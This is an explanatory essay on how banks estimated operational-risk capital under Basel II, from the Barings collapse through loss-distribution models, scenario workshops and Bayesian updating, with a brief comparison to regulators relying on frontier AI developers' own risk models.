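# What the withdrawal of banks' own operational-risk models teaches about estimating the risks of frontier AI

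## What is operational risk, and why were banks allowed to model it?

Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. For a bank, this includes employee fraud, a computer failure that stops payments, an office fire, and the fines and settlements that follow when the bank has misled its customers. Since the mid-2000s, international rules have required banks to hold capital against such losses, and at first they let large banks calculate the amount using their own statistical models.

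The rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of bank supervisors and central banks that the central bank governors of the Group of Ten countries set up in 1975. National authorities write its standards into their own rulebooks. The Committee's definition of operational risk, in the chapter *Operational Risk* of its 2004 framework, Basel II, covers legal risk, including fines, punitive damages and private settlements. It excludes damage to reputation and strategic risk, such as a bad decision to enter a market.

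### Barings

The term spread after February 1995, when Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed. Nick Leeson ran its futures subsidiary in Singapore. His authorised job was to profit from price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, which his managers considered low-risk because it left no open bet on the market. But he had been making open bets on Japanese shares and government bonds for two and a half years. He also controlled the back office, the staff who record and settle trades, so he could hide the losses in secret accounts.

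The hidden loss passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994, according to the statement to Parliament in Hansard (1995). Then the Japanese market fell. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), which summarises the official British inquiry, puts the loss at £827 million by 27 February 1995, and at £927 million including the cost of closing the positions. The whole Barings group had capital of about £350 million.

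The inquiry blamed managers for the loss, though it could also be called a market loss because the money was lost when share prices moved. Managers had not asked why a supposedly riskless business earned so much, or limited the cash that Singapore kept requesting, and they acted late or not at all on an internal audit of August 1994 that had pointed to many of the weaknesses. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016) recall in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach* that the industry could not place the loss under either market risk or credit risk (the risk that borrowers fail to repay), and for a time defined operational risk as whatever was neither. That definition was little help in measuring it. Under the later Basel II rules, a trading loss with an operational cause counts as operational, while a loan loss with an operational cause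 stays under credit risk.

The Reserve Bank of Australia also concluded that statistical returns to the supervisor would rarely give early warning of trouble in a trading business, since a quarter of the eventual gross losses had come on a single day. It said supervisors should look instead at how banks themselves identify, measure and control risk. Within a decade, banks were using their own methods to calculate the minimum capital the law required.

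### Capital, and the rules that set it

*Bank capital and liquidity* (Farag, Harland and Nixon, 2013) explains that capital is a source of funding, not money kept in a vault. It consists mainly of shareholders' money and retained profits, which the bank does not have to pay back. Suppose a bank has £100 of assets, funded by £92 of deposits and other debt and £8 of capital. If it loses £5, its capital falls to £3 and it can still repay everyone it borrowed from. If it loses £10, its debts exceed its assets and it is insolvent. Barings became insolvent in this way, because its losses far exceeded its capital.

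Banks expect some losses every year and can cover them through their prices. A lender that expects 5% of its loans to fail must charge a little over 5% interest to break even. Capital covers unexpected losses, meaning those above the average.

A bank's minimum capital depends on its risk-weighted assets. The rules scale each asset up or down according to its riskiness, add up the results, and require capital of at least 8% of the total. Operational risks, such as computer failures, have no asset to weight, so the bank first works out the capital it needs for them and then multiplies by 12.5, the inverse of 8%, to convert that amount into risk-weighted assets. A requirement of €800 million becomes €10 billion of risk-weighted assets, which the bank can add to its figures for credit and market risk.

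Before Basel II, banks faced no separate capital charge for operational risk. The first accord, in 1988, measured credit risk so roughly that the capital it required also served as a buffer against risks nobody had measured. The Basel Committee's consultation paper *Operational Risk* (2001) explained that measuring credit risk more closely would shrink this buffer, and it therefore proposed an explicit charge. Lacking loss data, the Committee relied on a small sample of banks that had their own capital models and attributed, on average, 20% of their capital to operational risk. It provisionally set the target for the charge at 20% of the existing regulatory minimum.

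Basel II arranged its requirements in three "pillars". Pillar 1 is the minimum capital that every bank must hold, calculated by rule. Pillar 2 is supervisory review, in which the bank assesses how much capital its risks require, and the supervisor examines that assessment and can demand more than the minimum. According to the Financial Stability Institute's *Pillar 2 framework* (2019), Pillar 2 also covers strategic and reputational risk, along with other things that the Pillar 1 figures miss. Pillar 3 is public disclosure. A supervisor can treat a doubtful model as one piece of evidence among several under Pillar 2, but not under Pillar 1, where the model's output is the requirement.

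### Three ways to calculate the charge

Basel II offered banks three increasingly sophisticated methods for operational risk. The simplest, described in the Basel Committee's *Basic indicator approach* (2019), required a bank to hold capital equal to a flat 15% of its average gross income over three years. Gross income is roughly what a bank earns from interest, fees and trading before running costs. The average excluded years of negative income, so a bank with gross income of €10 billion, €12 billion and −€1 billion would average the first two years and need €1.65 billion in capital.

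The second method applied a different percentage to each of eight business lines. In the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* (2019) (a different thing from the formula of the same name that the Committee adopted in 2017) the rates were:

| Business line | Share of gross income |
|---|---|
| Corporate finance | 18% |
| Trading and sales | 18% |
| Payment and settlement | 18% |
| Commercial banking | 15% |
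| Agency services | 15% |
| Retail banking | 12% |
| Asset management | 12% |
| Retail brokerage | 12% |

A bank with €8 billion of income from retail banking and €2 billion from trading would need €1.32 billion, compared with €1.5 billion at the flat rate.

Both methods use income as a stand-in for risk, and it is a poor one. Two banks with the same income in the same businesses get the same charge, even if one of them lets its traders settle their own trades. The charge can also fall when it should rise. Trading losses reduce gross income, so a bank that has just discovered a rogue trader like Leeson may see its requirement fall. Something similar happened on a large scale. Peters and colleagues quote the Committee's 2014 observation that requirements under the simple methods had stayed flat or fallen while operational losses grew during and after the financial crisis.

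Under the third method, the advanced measurement approach (AMA), a bank built an internal model, and the bank's capital requirement equalled the model's output.

### What a bank had to show

The Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019), the rulebook chapter that contains the conditions, required a bank to get its supervisor's approval before using the AMA. The supervisor first had to monitor the model for a period and judge whether it was credible. Directors and senior managers had to take an active part in overseeing operational risk. An independent unit had to design the measurement system, and auditors had to review it regularly. The bank also had to use the results in its daily management, for example in dividing capital among its businesses, so that the model did not exist only for the regulator's benefit.

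The model had to estimate the 99.9th percentile of losses over one year, which is the loss that, according to the model, the bank would exceed in only one year in 1,000. The Committee chose this level to match its standard for credit risk. It did not prescribe a statistical method because, it said, methods were still evolving. Most banks settled on the loss-distribution approach, which combines how often losses occur with how large they are.

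Whatever the method, the model had to draw on four kinds of information:

- Internal losses, from the bank's own records. The rules asked for at least five years of them, or three when a bank first adopted the AMA, and suggested €10,000 as an example of the size below which a bank might leave losses out.
- External losses, from public reports or from data that banks pooled, chiefly to inform the bank about rare and severe events that it had not suffered itself.
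- Scenario analysis, in which experienced managers and risk specialists estimated how bad a plausible severe loss could be.
- Business-environment and control factors, meaning measurable features of the bank that make losses more or less likely, such as the complexity of its activities or the quality of its checks.

The bank decided how much weight to give each kind of evidence and had to defend its choice. The Basel Committee expected the weights to vary. Where a business had many recorded losses, the estimate could be based mostly on those records. Where losses were few and a handful of very large ones dominated the total, the Committee conceded that such an estimate would be unreliable, and that scenarios and control factors might need more weight. The rules therefore allowed for estimates based mainly on expert judgement in the businesses with the most dangerous losses.

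To keep the data comparable, the Committee sorted losses into a grid of 56 cells, with the eight business lines from the table above on one side and seven event types on the other. Two of the event types cover fraud, either by the bank's own staff (internal fraud) or by outsiders (external fraud). The other five cover disputes with employees and accidents at work, improper treatment of customers or other bad business practices, damage to property, breakdowns of systems, and mistakes in handling transactions. Leeson's hidden trades would go under internal fraud in trading and sales, but other cases are less obvious. Ames, Schuermann and Scott (2015), in *Bank Capital for Operational Risk*, ask whether the rigging of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate that banks helped to set, was internal fraud or a bad business practice. The choice mattered because a large new loss might barely affect the model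 in one cell but multiply the capital figure in another.

### What regulators hoped for

The Committee wanted capital requirements to reflect risk more closely than a percentage of income could, and it wanted to reward banks for improving. In its 2001 consultation, it planned to set the three methods so that a typical bank's capital charge would fall as it moved to a more sophisticated one. A bank that had made such a move could not return to a simpler method.

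The discount was meant to reward both better risk management and more precise measurement. A bank can measure its risks precisely and still manage them badly, so the AMA tried to link the two through the fourth input. A bank that tightened its controls could in principle reflect the change in its model straight away, without waiting years for its loss records to improve. The rules also let banks use insurance to offset up to 20% of the charge.

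In 2001 the Basel Committee described operational-risk measurement at most banks as being at an early stage, and mentioned the loss-distribution approach only as something it might permit in the future. Three years later Basel II permitted it. This gave banks more freedom to model operational risk, the newest branch of risk measurement, than credit risk, for which they had far more data. *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (2006) let banks supply estimates as inputs to the capital calculation for credit risk, but did not accept the results of full credit-risk models. The Committee seems to have allowed operational-risk models partly because it hoped that doing so would lead banks to improve them. It was urging banks to build shared loss databases and develop their methods, and a lower capital charge gave them a reason to.

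Basel did not require banks to use the AMA, but Ames and colleagues note that regulators in the United States required it of the largest banks.

The sums were large. Ames and colleagues found that at 16 big banks in Europe, Australia and Canada, operational risk's average share of risk-weighted assets rose from 9% in 2008 to 13% in 2012. The amount rose from $559 billion to $737 billion, which at the 8% minimum meant an increase in capital from about $45 billion to $59 billion. At eight American banks in the second quarter of 2014, the share ranged from 16% to 32%, with a median of 24%.

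It is less clear why the American figures were so much higher. American banks faced far heavier legal liability, and US regulators' fines and penalties on financial institutions came to $31.3 billion in 2012 and $43.4 billion in 2013. But Ames and colleagues thought the more likely explanation was that US supervisors approved more conservative models, rather than that American banks carried twice the operational risk. They had an interest in the matter, since two of them worked for the consultancy Oliver Wyman and Scott took part under a consulting arrangement with State Street, the bank with the 32% share. Still, the shares come from the banks' own published disclosures. Operational risk remains a substantial part of banks' risk-weighted assets. In the second quarter of 2026 it made up £375 billion of UK banks' £3,118 billion total, about 12%, according to the Bank of England's *Banking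 sector regulatory capital* (2026).

Researchers now propose probabilistic risk models for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, and regulators will have to decide how far to rely on the numbers when they come from the developers. Bank supervisors have already faced a similar decision. They accepted banks' own probabilities of rare and severe harm and based a binding requirement on them, but later stopped. In December 2017 the Committee replaced all three methods of calculating the requirement with a single formula. The two cases differ in important ways. A bank's model estimated the bank's own losses, in money, while much of the harm that people fear from AI would fall on outsiders and has no agreed price. But supervisors gave up on the banks' models even though banks had advantages that AI developers lack, including years of recorded losses and a common definition of what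 to count.

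## How did a loss-distribution model produce a capital figure?

The loss-distribution approach (LDA) came to banking from insurance. To estimate what next year's claims might cost, an insurer separately estimates how many claims will arrive (frequency) and how large each will be (severity), then combines the two. Frachot, Georges and Roncalli (2001), in *Loss Distribution Approach for operational risk*, worked through the same calculation for operational losses at the French bank Crédit Lyonnais. The Basel Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2009) surveyed 42 banks that used the AMA or were serious candidates for it. Nearly all of them modelled frequency and severity separately.

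For one category of loss, the year's total is a random sum:

$$Z = X_1 + X_2 + \cdots + X_N$$

Here $N$ is the number of losses in the year and each $X$ is the size of one loss. Both the number and the sizes are random. The capital figure is the 99.9% quantile of $Z$, the amount $z$ for which $\Pr[Z > z] = 0.001$.

*Analytic Loss Distributional Approach Models for Operational Risk* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2011) explains that modelling the number of losses separately from their size lets a modeller adjust one without changing the other. A bank that grows should expect more losses, whereas inflation makes each loss larger and a new insurance policy changes how much of each loss the bank pays.

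Suppose a bank suffers an average of ten fairly large losses a year in one category, and the loss sizes, in euros, follow a lognormal distribution with parameters $\mu = 12$ and $\sigma = 2.5$. Peters and colleagues used these values in their 2016 paper on the replacement of the AMA.

### Sorting and cleaning the losses

The bank first sorted its losses into risk cells, groups of losses similar enough for one pair of distributions to describe. Different kinds of loss vary widely in frequency and size. *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* (Shevchenko and Peters, 2013) reproduces figures that US banks reported for 1999 to 2004. External fraud made up 39% of the events but 5% of the money lost, while clients, products and business practices (the cell for most lawsuits over misconduct) made up 9% of the events and 80% of the money.

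A bank could define its own cells as long as it could map them back to the Basel grid. *Capital Estimation and Operational Risk Modelling Issues* (Kalkbrener, 2006), a presentation of Deutsche Bank's model, reports that the bank merged internal with external fraud, and property damage with system failures. In the Basel Committee's survey, one bank put all its losses in a single cell, and four used more than 1,000 cells. Narrow cells separate card fraud from lawsuits, but they leave few losses in each cell to estimate from.

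Some losses belong to two cells. Suppose a bank pays a fine of 100 million and charges 70 million to one business line and 30 million to another. Recording these as two separate losses would hide the size of the fine. Deutsche Bank would have entered the full 100 million in both cells, with a weight of 70% in one and 30% in the other.

A reporting threshold of around €10,000 left a gap at the lower end of most banks' records. Under the example's lognormal distribution, about 13% of losses fall below €10,000, so the bank would record only 8.7 of its ten losses in an average year. It can correct for the gap if it assumes that the missing losses follow the same distribution as the rest. Write $f(x)$ for the probability density of a loss of size $x$, $F(x)$ for the probability that a loss is no larger than $x$, and $L$ for the threshold. The bank fits its severity curve to the recorded losses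 using the density

$$\frac{f(x)}{1 - F(L)}, \qquad x \ge L,$$

which describes the size of a loss given that it is at least $L$. Then it divides the recorded frequency by $1 - F(L)$, and 8.7 divided by 0.87 gives back the ten losses a year. Shevchenko (2008), in *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk*, compared this with the easier course of fitting the curve as though the records were complete. Without the small losses, the sizes look less spread out than they are, and the easier course typically understates capital by a wide margin, even when the tail is heavy.

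To estimate the upper end of the severity distribution, banks added external losses. Some came from consortia such as ORX, whose members share losses above €20,000. Others came from commercial databases of publicly reported losses of about $1 million or more. Banks can keep small losses out of the news more easily than large ones, and Horbenko, Ruckdeschel and Bae (2010) warn in *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* that such samples contain too many very large losses.

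Deutsche Bank handled this by filtering the external losses and then reweighting them. It removed its own losses, loan fraud, and the losses of insurers and non-financial firms from the public database, and each business line reviewed what was left. Its analysts then compared the public losses with the consortium's, which they assumed were free of the reporting bias. They lowered the probability of the largest public losses and raised that of the smaller ones until the two distributions matched, without changing the size of any loss. They did not adjust for the size of the bank that suffered each loss, because they thought size mattered less for severity. Shevchenko describes the alternative of dividing each loss by a measure of the bank's business, such as its gross income, before pooling the data.

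Old losses raised a similar problem, since a bank changes over time. Deutsche Bank gave each loss full weight in the severity estimate for five years, then reduced the weight linearly to zero over the next 20 years. It estimated frequency from only its own losses in the last five years.

### How many losses in a year?

For frequency most banks used the Poisson distribution, which describes the number of events in a period when they occur independently at a constant average rate. The probability of exactly $k$ losses in a year is

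$$\Pr[N = k] = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

where $\lambda$ is the average number a year. Since $\lambda$ is the only parameter, estimating it is simple. A bank with 50 losses in five years sets $\lambda = 10$, and the formula then implies that about 92% of years will bring between five and 15 losses. In the Committee's survey 39 of the 42 banks used the Poisson distribution. Eight used the negative binomial, some of them alongside it, which lets the count vary more from year to year. Deutsche Bank built both into its system but used the Poisson in every cell, because the difference to its capital was negligible.

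A simple average works badly in a cell with hardly any losses. Five years without one would imply $\lambda = 0$, and so no capital. Shevchenko shows how to combine a bank's own record with outside evidence using Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability as data arrive. Suppose that external data suggest 0.5 losses a year in such a cell, with a two-in-three chance that the bank's true rate lies between 0.25 and 0.75. After $T$ years, the bank's own average gets a weight of about $T/(T + 6.8)$, which rises as its record lengthens, and the external estimate gets the rest. After five years without a loss, the bank's average of zero gets a weight of 42%, and the combined estimate is 0.29 losses a year.

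### How large is each loss?

A loss is lognormal if its logarithm follows the familiar bell curve. The parameters $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that logarithm, and $\sigma$ therefore controls how far apart small and large losses lie. In the example the median loss is $e^{12}$, or about €163,000. Moving one standard deviation up or down multiplies or divides the loss by $e^{2.5}$, about 12, so roughly two-thirds of losses fall between €13,000 and €2 million. The average loss is much larger than the median:

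$$E[X] = e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2} = e^{15.125} \approx €3.7\text{ million}$$

About nine in ten losses are smaller than this average, because a few enormous losses pull it up. The lognormal distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a loss exceeding a given size eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve as that size increases.

A bank had to choose a mathematical curve and extend it past its data, because a few dozen observations give almost no direct information about a loss that occurs once in 10,000. The procedure in *On the Selection of Loss Severity Distributions to Model Operational Risk* (2021) is typical. For each cell, the modeller takes several candidate families of curves, finds the parameters of each by maximum likelihood (the values that make the recorded losses most probable), and selects one. Statistical tests of fit help with the choice, but the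 Basel Committee also endorsed a criterion from two researchers, Dutta and Perry, that the curve should lead to a realistic capital estimate. A modeller could therefore reject a curve that fitted the losses well if the capital figure it produced seemed unrealistic.

Many banks used one curve for ordinary losses and another for the tail. The usual candidate for the tail was the generalised Pareto distribution, which comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large values. Under fairly general conditions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold $u$ approximately follow

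$$\Pr[X - u > y \mid X > u] = \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

whatever the distribution below the threshold looks like. The scale parameter $\beta$ stretches the curve, and the shape parameter $\xi$ sets how heavy the tail is. If $\xi$ is 1 or more, the tail is so heavy that the average loss is infinite. In the Committee's survey 13 banks used this distribution for the tail, while 14 used a lognormal for the whole range.

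Deutsche Bank combined these methods. For smaller losses it used its own recorded losses without fitting a curve, and for medium ones it added external losses and managers' scenarios. It used a version of the generalised Pareto curve, averaged with the data, only for losses above €50 million.

### Simulating the year

No simple formula gives the exact distribution of a random sum of lognormal losses, so banks usually computed it by Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing random numbers many times over. For one cell the steps are:

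1. Draw the number of losses in the year from the frequency distribution.
2. Draw a size for each of those losses from the severity distribution.
3. Add the sizes to get the total for the year.
4. Repeat for many simulated years, sort the totals, and find the one that only 0.1% of years exceed.

In the example, the bank has an average of ten losses a year, averaging €3.7 million each, so its average annual loss is €37 million. Most years total less than that, and in half of all years the largest single loss is below about €6.6 million. With 100,000 simulated years, the capital figure is roughly the total of the 100th-worst year. Peters and colleagues simulated this process and found a 99.9% quantile of €1.87 billion, about 50 times the average annual loss. Multiplied by 12.5, this adds more than €23 billion to the bank's risk-weighted assets. The €1.87 billion capital figure is realistic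 for a large bank. Shevchenko and Peters put operational-risk capital at each of the major Australian banks in 2012 at about 1.8 to 2.5 billion Australian dollars.

Simulation also adds error. In 100,000 simulated years, the number of years beyond the true 99.9% quantile will usually be between 80 and 120, not exactly 100. In the example, this gives the estimated quantile a 95% range of about €1.7 billion to €2.1 billion, even if every parameter is right. Simulating a million years narrows the range to about 4% on either side. Shevchenko also describes two faster numerical methods, Panjer recursion and the fast Fourier transform, which calculate the distribution without random draws. Longer simulations and these methods reduce only the numerical error, not the errors in the parameters.

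### Why one loss makes the bad year

There is a shortcut that gives nearly the same answer in one line, and it also explains what the answer depends on. Take an amount $z$ far above anything the bank normally loses. A single loss exceeds $z$ with probability $1 - F(z)$, and the bank has $\lambda$ losses a year on average, so the chance that at least one loss in the year exceeds $z$ is about $\lambda(1 - F(z))$. With heavy-tailed losses the year's total almost never exceeds a very high $z$ unless one loss does so by itself. Therefore

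$$\Pr[Z > z] \approx \lambda\,(1 - F(z)).$$

Setting this equal to 0.001 and solving for $z$ gives

$$\text{capital} \approx F^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{0.001}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $F^{-1}$ turns a probability into the corresponding loss size. This is the single-loss approximation, which Horbenko and colleagues credit to Böcker and Klüppelberg. It replaces a question about the worst year in 1,000 with a question about one very rare loss.

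With ten losses a year, $1 - 0.001/10$ is 0.9999, so the bank needs the 99.99% quantile of severity, the size that only one loss in 10,000 exceeds. At ten losses a year, a loss like that comes along once in 1,000 years on average. The corresponding point on the standard bell curve is 3.719 standard deviations above the mean, and the loss is

$$e^{12 + 2.5 \times 3.719} \approx €1.78\text{ billion}.$$

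A common refinement adds the average annual loss, here €37 million, to account for the other losses in the same year. This gives €1.81 billion, within about 3% of the simulated figure.

One loss accounts for nearly all of the total in an extreme year because a single huge loss is much more likely than two smaller ones that add up to the same amount. Under the example's distribution, a year with one loss of at least €1.8 billion occurs about once in 1,000 years, whereas a year with two losses of at least €900 million occurs about once in 250,000. Doubling the size of an already huge loss makes it only about three times rarer, while a second huge loss in the same year requires another rare event.

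The bank would need only about one-eighteenth of the capital if its loss sizes followed an exponential distribution, which has a lighter tail. With the same ten losses a year averaging €3.7 million, the 99.9% year would cost about €100 million. The 99.99% quantile for a single loss would be €34 million, so a year that bad would consist of many losses, either somewhat larger or more numerous than usual. The single-loss approximation would therefore be badly wrong.

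For heavy tails, the frequency distribution enters the approximation only through its average, which is why Deutsche Bank could ignore the choice between Poisson and negative binomial. The average has a moderate effect, and doubling $\lambda$ from 10 to 20 raises the example's capital by about 55%. Almost everything else depends on the far end of the severity curve, and even a small change in $\sigma$ changes the capital figure a lot. De Jongh, de Wet and colleagues call the accuracy of the severity tail the most important driver of a reasonable capital estimate, and ORX's *Severity modelling practice notes* (2015) describe severity as the part of the LDA that practitioners generally find hardest.

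With a generalised Pareto tail, the approximation becomes

$$\text{capital} \approx u + \frac{\beta}{\xi}\left[(1000\,\lambda_u)^{\xi} - 1\right]$$

where $\lambda_u$ is the average number of losses a year above the threshold $u$. The shape parameter is an exponent here, acting on a number in the hundreds or thousands.

### Adding the cells

A bank has many cells, and its total loss is the sum of the losses in all of them. The Basel rules took a cautious default: the bank calculated the 99.9% quantile for each cell and added up the results. This amounts to assuming that every cell has its one-in-1,000-year loss in the same year. A bank could assume weaker dependence between cells only if it satisfied its supervisor that its estimates of that dependence were sound.

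The default of adding the cells' capital figures could greatly increase the capital a bank had to hold. For a bank with two cells, each identical to the example, the sum is €3.63 billion. If the cells are independent, they behave like a single cell with 20 losses a year, for which the approximation gives €2.80 billion, 23% less. Shevchenko remarks that reductions of 20% were not uncommon.

Diversification can also raise capital instead of lowering it. With a generalised Pareto tail, doubling the number of losses multiplies the capital by about $2^\xi$. Two independent cells together therefore need less than twice the capital of one if $\xi$ is below 1, but more than twice as much if $\xi$ is above 1. In the second case, the default of adding the cells' capital figures is no longer the cautious choice.

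To model partial dependence between cells, banks mostly used a copula, a function that links several distributions while leaving each one unchanged. With the most common kind, the Gaussian copula, the modeller draws a set of correlated numbers from bell curves, one for each cell, and converts each number to a percentile. If the fraud cell's number is at the 90th percentile, the simulated year has that cell's 90th-percentile number of losses or, in other versions, its 90th-percentile total loss. Because the draws are correlated, bad years in different cells tend to coincide.

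In the Committee's survey, 15 banks used a Gaussian copula to model dependence between cells, and 12 did not model dependence at all. Banks most often used expert judgement to set the strength of the dependence; 17 did so, compared with 15 that used internal loss data. The Committee warned that the Gaussian copula might understate the chance of extreme losses in several cells at once, because it makes the cells behave almost independently in the most extreme years.

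The copula's effect on capital also depended on where the bank applied it. Deutsche Bank linked only the numbers of losses in different cells and left the sizes of separate events independent. Kalkbrener reports that these frequency correlations had a limited effect on capital, which follows from the single-loss argument. Frauds and lawsuits may both be more frequent in the same year, but a giant fraud doesn't make a giant lawsuit more likely. Linking the cells' total losses has a stronger effect, and 14 of the surveyed banks did this.

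Banks then made a few adjustments to the total to get the capital requirement. A bank could subtract the expected loss if it could show that it already covered that amount in other ways. In the example, this would lower the requirement by only €37 million. Deutsche Bank accounted for insurance by subtracting from each simulated loss what its policies would pay, after the deductible and up to the policy's limit. It then adjusted each business division's capital for the quality of the division's controls.

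### What the calculation assumes

Within each cell, the standard model treats losses as independent events, so one fraud does not change the probability of another. It also treats frequency as independent of severity, so losses do not tend to be larger in years when there are more of them. A copula can link different cells, but it usually leaves both assumptions unchanged within each cell.

The model also assumes that the loss process is stable. All losses in a cell must come from the same severity distribution, and next year's losses must come from the distribution the bank fitted to past ones, after adjusting for known changes such as growth or inflation. The bank extends this distribution below the reporting threshold to account for losses it did not record, and above its recorded losses to calculate capital. A bank with five years of records and ten losses a year therefore uses about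 50 losses to estimate the size of a loss that occurs once in 10,000 losses.

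## How did banks put numbers on losses they had never had?

Most banks have never caught a rogue trader, so their loss records include nothing like the fraud that bankrupted Barings, or the €4.9 billion that the French bank Société Générale lost on unauthorised trades in 2008. Basel II therefore required scenario analysis, in which a bank asked people who knew the business how often a severe loss might happen and how large it could be.

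These judgements had a large effect on capital. In the Basel Committee's survey of 42 banks, 31 used scenarios directly in their capital calculation, and at those banks scenarios accounted for a median of 55% of the result. The corresponding medians were 37% for external losses and 31% for the banks' own losses.

### From a workshop to a distribution

A bank first had to choose its scenarios. The Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009) gathered 9,687 scenarios from 65 banks, and the median bank used 115. A scenario could cover the whole banking group or a single business line. The bank also had to draw clear boundaries between scenarios. Otherwise two workshops might both count a hidden trading position, one as fraud and the other as a failure to check trades, or both might omit it because each assumed the other had counted it.

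Suppose a large bank chooses a scenario in which a trader on the derivatives desk hides unauthorised positions for months, as Leeson did. The operational-risk team invites the head of the desk, the back-office staff who confirm and settle trades, and someone from the legal department. It sends them records of the bank's own trading errors and near misses, accounts of the losses at Barings and Société Générale, and the latest audit findings. It also tells them to include fines, legal fees, and the cost of closing the positions and hiring outside investigators in the estimate, but to exclude business lost through a damaged reputation.

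The participants then meet to work out how a trader could get past the checks, how large the position could grow before anyone noticed, and how far the market might move while the bank was closing it. Of the 42 banks in the survey, 38 held workshops and 29 interviewed people individually; many used both. The facilitator asks for numbers only after the participants have worked through the scenario. Among the 65 banks in the data exercise, 34 asked for one loss size and one frequency per scenario, 18 asked for the loss at set percentiles, and 13 asked how often losses would fall within each of several size ranges.

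Suppose the group settles on one event in 20 years, with a typical loss of €60 million and a worst case of €600 million. "Worst case" is ambiguous, so the modeller must define it. If the typical loss is the median and 5% of events exceed the worst case, the group's answers imply a loss of €60 million or more once every 40 years on average, and one of €600 million or more once every 400 years. It helps to read the answers back in this form, because someone who accepted €600 million as a worst case may well object to "once in 400 years". Shevchenko and Peters report that many managers know little probability theory, but that operational-risk experts understand questions about how often a loss will exceed a given amount.

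People outside the workshop then challenge the estimates. In their *Interagency Guidance on The Advanced Measurement Approaches for Operational Risk* (2011), the four federal agencies that then supervised American banks (the Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and OTS) asked for an independent challenge, written reasons for each estimate and a way of learning from past workshops. They assumed the estimates would contain some bias, such as overconfidence or anchoring on a figure in the briefing papers. In the survey, 33 banks also revisited scenarios after a major reorganisation, and 31 did so after a major loss.

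Finally, the modeller turns the answers into distributions. The frequency is Poisson with $\lambda = 0.05$. For a lognormal severity, the median gives $\mu = \ln(60\text{ million}) \approx 17.9$, and the worst case, as the 95th percentile, gives

$$\sigma = \frac{\ln(600/60)}{1.645} \approx 1.40.$$

Under the single-loss approximation, the one-in-1,000-year loss from this scenario is the 98th percentile of severity ($1 - 0.001/0.05 = 0.98$), or about €1.06 billion.

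The same expert answers can produce very different results, depending on how the modeller interprets "worst case". If only one event in 100 exceeds €600 million, $\sigma$ falls to 0.99 and the one-in-1,000-year loss falls to about €460 million. If one event in ten does, that loss is €2.4 billion.

### Putting scenarios and losses together

The bank now has a distribution from its experts and another from its loss records, and it has to combine them.

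Some banks added hypothetical losses from scenarios to their recorded losses and fitted a single curve to both. In the survey, 12 banks added individual scenario losses to their data, and eight added losses simulated from a scenario distribution. Each added loss has to be weighted by how often experts expect it to occur. If they expect a €60 million loss once every 20 years, adding one to a five-year record implies that it happens every five years, so it should get a weight of only a quarter. Without such weights, the scenario losses would outweigh the recorded ones, because at many banks in the data exercise, scenarios above €10 million outnumbered recorded losses of that size by about 20 to one. When the Basel Committee accounted for the expected frequency of each scenario, the scenarios and the records of AMA banks implied broadly similar frequencies of large losses.

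A second approach keeps the sources separate and averages their severity curves:

$$F(x) = w_1 F_{\text{scenario}}(x) + w_2 F_{\text{internal}}(x) + (1 - w_1 - w_2)\,F_{\text{external}}(x)$$

Shevchenko and Peters class this among the ad hoc methods, because an expert also chooses the weights. The weights matter most in the tail. If only the scenario curve allows for billion-euro losses, doubling $w_1$ doubles the probability of such a loss. A more principled rule for combining estimates of a single quantity weights each in inverse proportion to its variance. An expert estimate with twice the standard deviation of the data-based one then gets a fifth of the total weight. But this rule assumes that neither estimate is biased, which can't be checked from the variances.

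The modeller can also fit the curve to real losses and then adjust it until it is consistent with the scenarios. Suppose a cell has ten losses a year and $\mu = 12$, as in the earlier example, but the recorded losses give $\sigma = 2.2$. The fitted curve then produces a loss of €600 million or more about once in 1,050 years. The rogue-trader scenario alone implies one every 400 years, and because the cell includes that scenario, its losses of this size must be at least as frequent. If $\mu$ stays fixed, the modeller has to raise $\sigma$ to 2.36 to meet this requirement, which raises the capital figure from about €580 million to €1.05 billion. With the original $\sigma$ of 2.5, the curve would already produce such a loss about every 200 years, so the scenario would change nothing. Shevchenko and Peters mention a related framework by the researcher Ergashev, which uses only the worst-case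 scenarios, on the grounds that the others contain no valuable information about the tail.

The most cautious option is to use scenarios only as a check. The bank calculates capital from its loss data, builds a separate model from its scenarios, and compares the two. The Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and OTS suggested putting a confidence interval around the data-based figure to help judge whether a difference was large enough to matter. If the data-based estimate were €580 million, with an interval from €400 million to €900 million, a scenario figure of €1.06 billion would fall outside the interval and give the bank reason to raise its estimate. But the interval is widest where losses are scarce, so a scenario figure is less likely to fall outside it and change the estimate there.

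### One event in 20 years, updated

The Bayesian method that combined external data with a bank's own record in the earlier frequency example can also start from an expert's view. That view then serves as the prior, the distribution that describes what the bank believes before it looks at its own record. For the yearly frequency $\lambda$ of a Poisson process, modellers like to use a Gamma distribution as the prior, because the update then needs only addition. If the prior has shape $a$ and rate $b$, its mean is $a/b$. After $n$ events in $T$ years, the updated distribution is again a Gamma, with shape $a + n$ and rate $b + T$, so the new estimate is

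$$\frac{a + n}{b + T}.$$

For the rogue trader, a shape of 1 and a rate of 20 give a mean of one event in 20 years. This prior counts for as much as 20 years of records with one event. If ten years then pass without a rogue trader, the shape stays at 1, the rate rises to 30, and the estimate falls to one event in 30 years. This estimate is also a weighted average of the bank's own record of zero events a year, with a weight of $T/(b+T)$, or one-third, and the expert's estimate of 0.05, with a weight of two-thirds.

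But "one event in 20 years" fixes only the ratio of $a$ to $b$. A shape of 5 with a rate of 100 gives the same mean as a shape of 0.25 with a rate of 5, but the first implies a more certain expert. With a shape of 1, the prior's central 95% range runs from one event in about 790 years to one in five, which suggests the expert knows very little about the frequency. With a shape of 5, it runs from one in 62 to one in ten.

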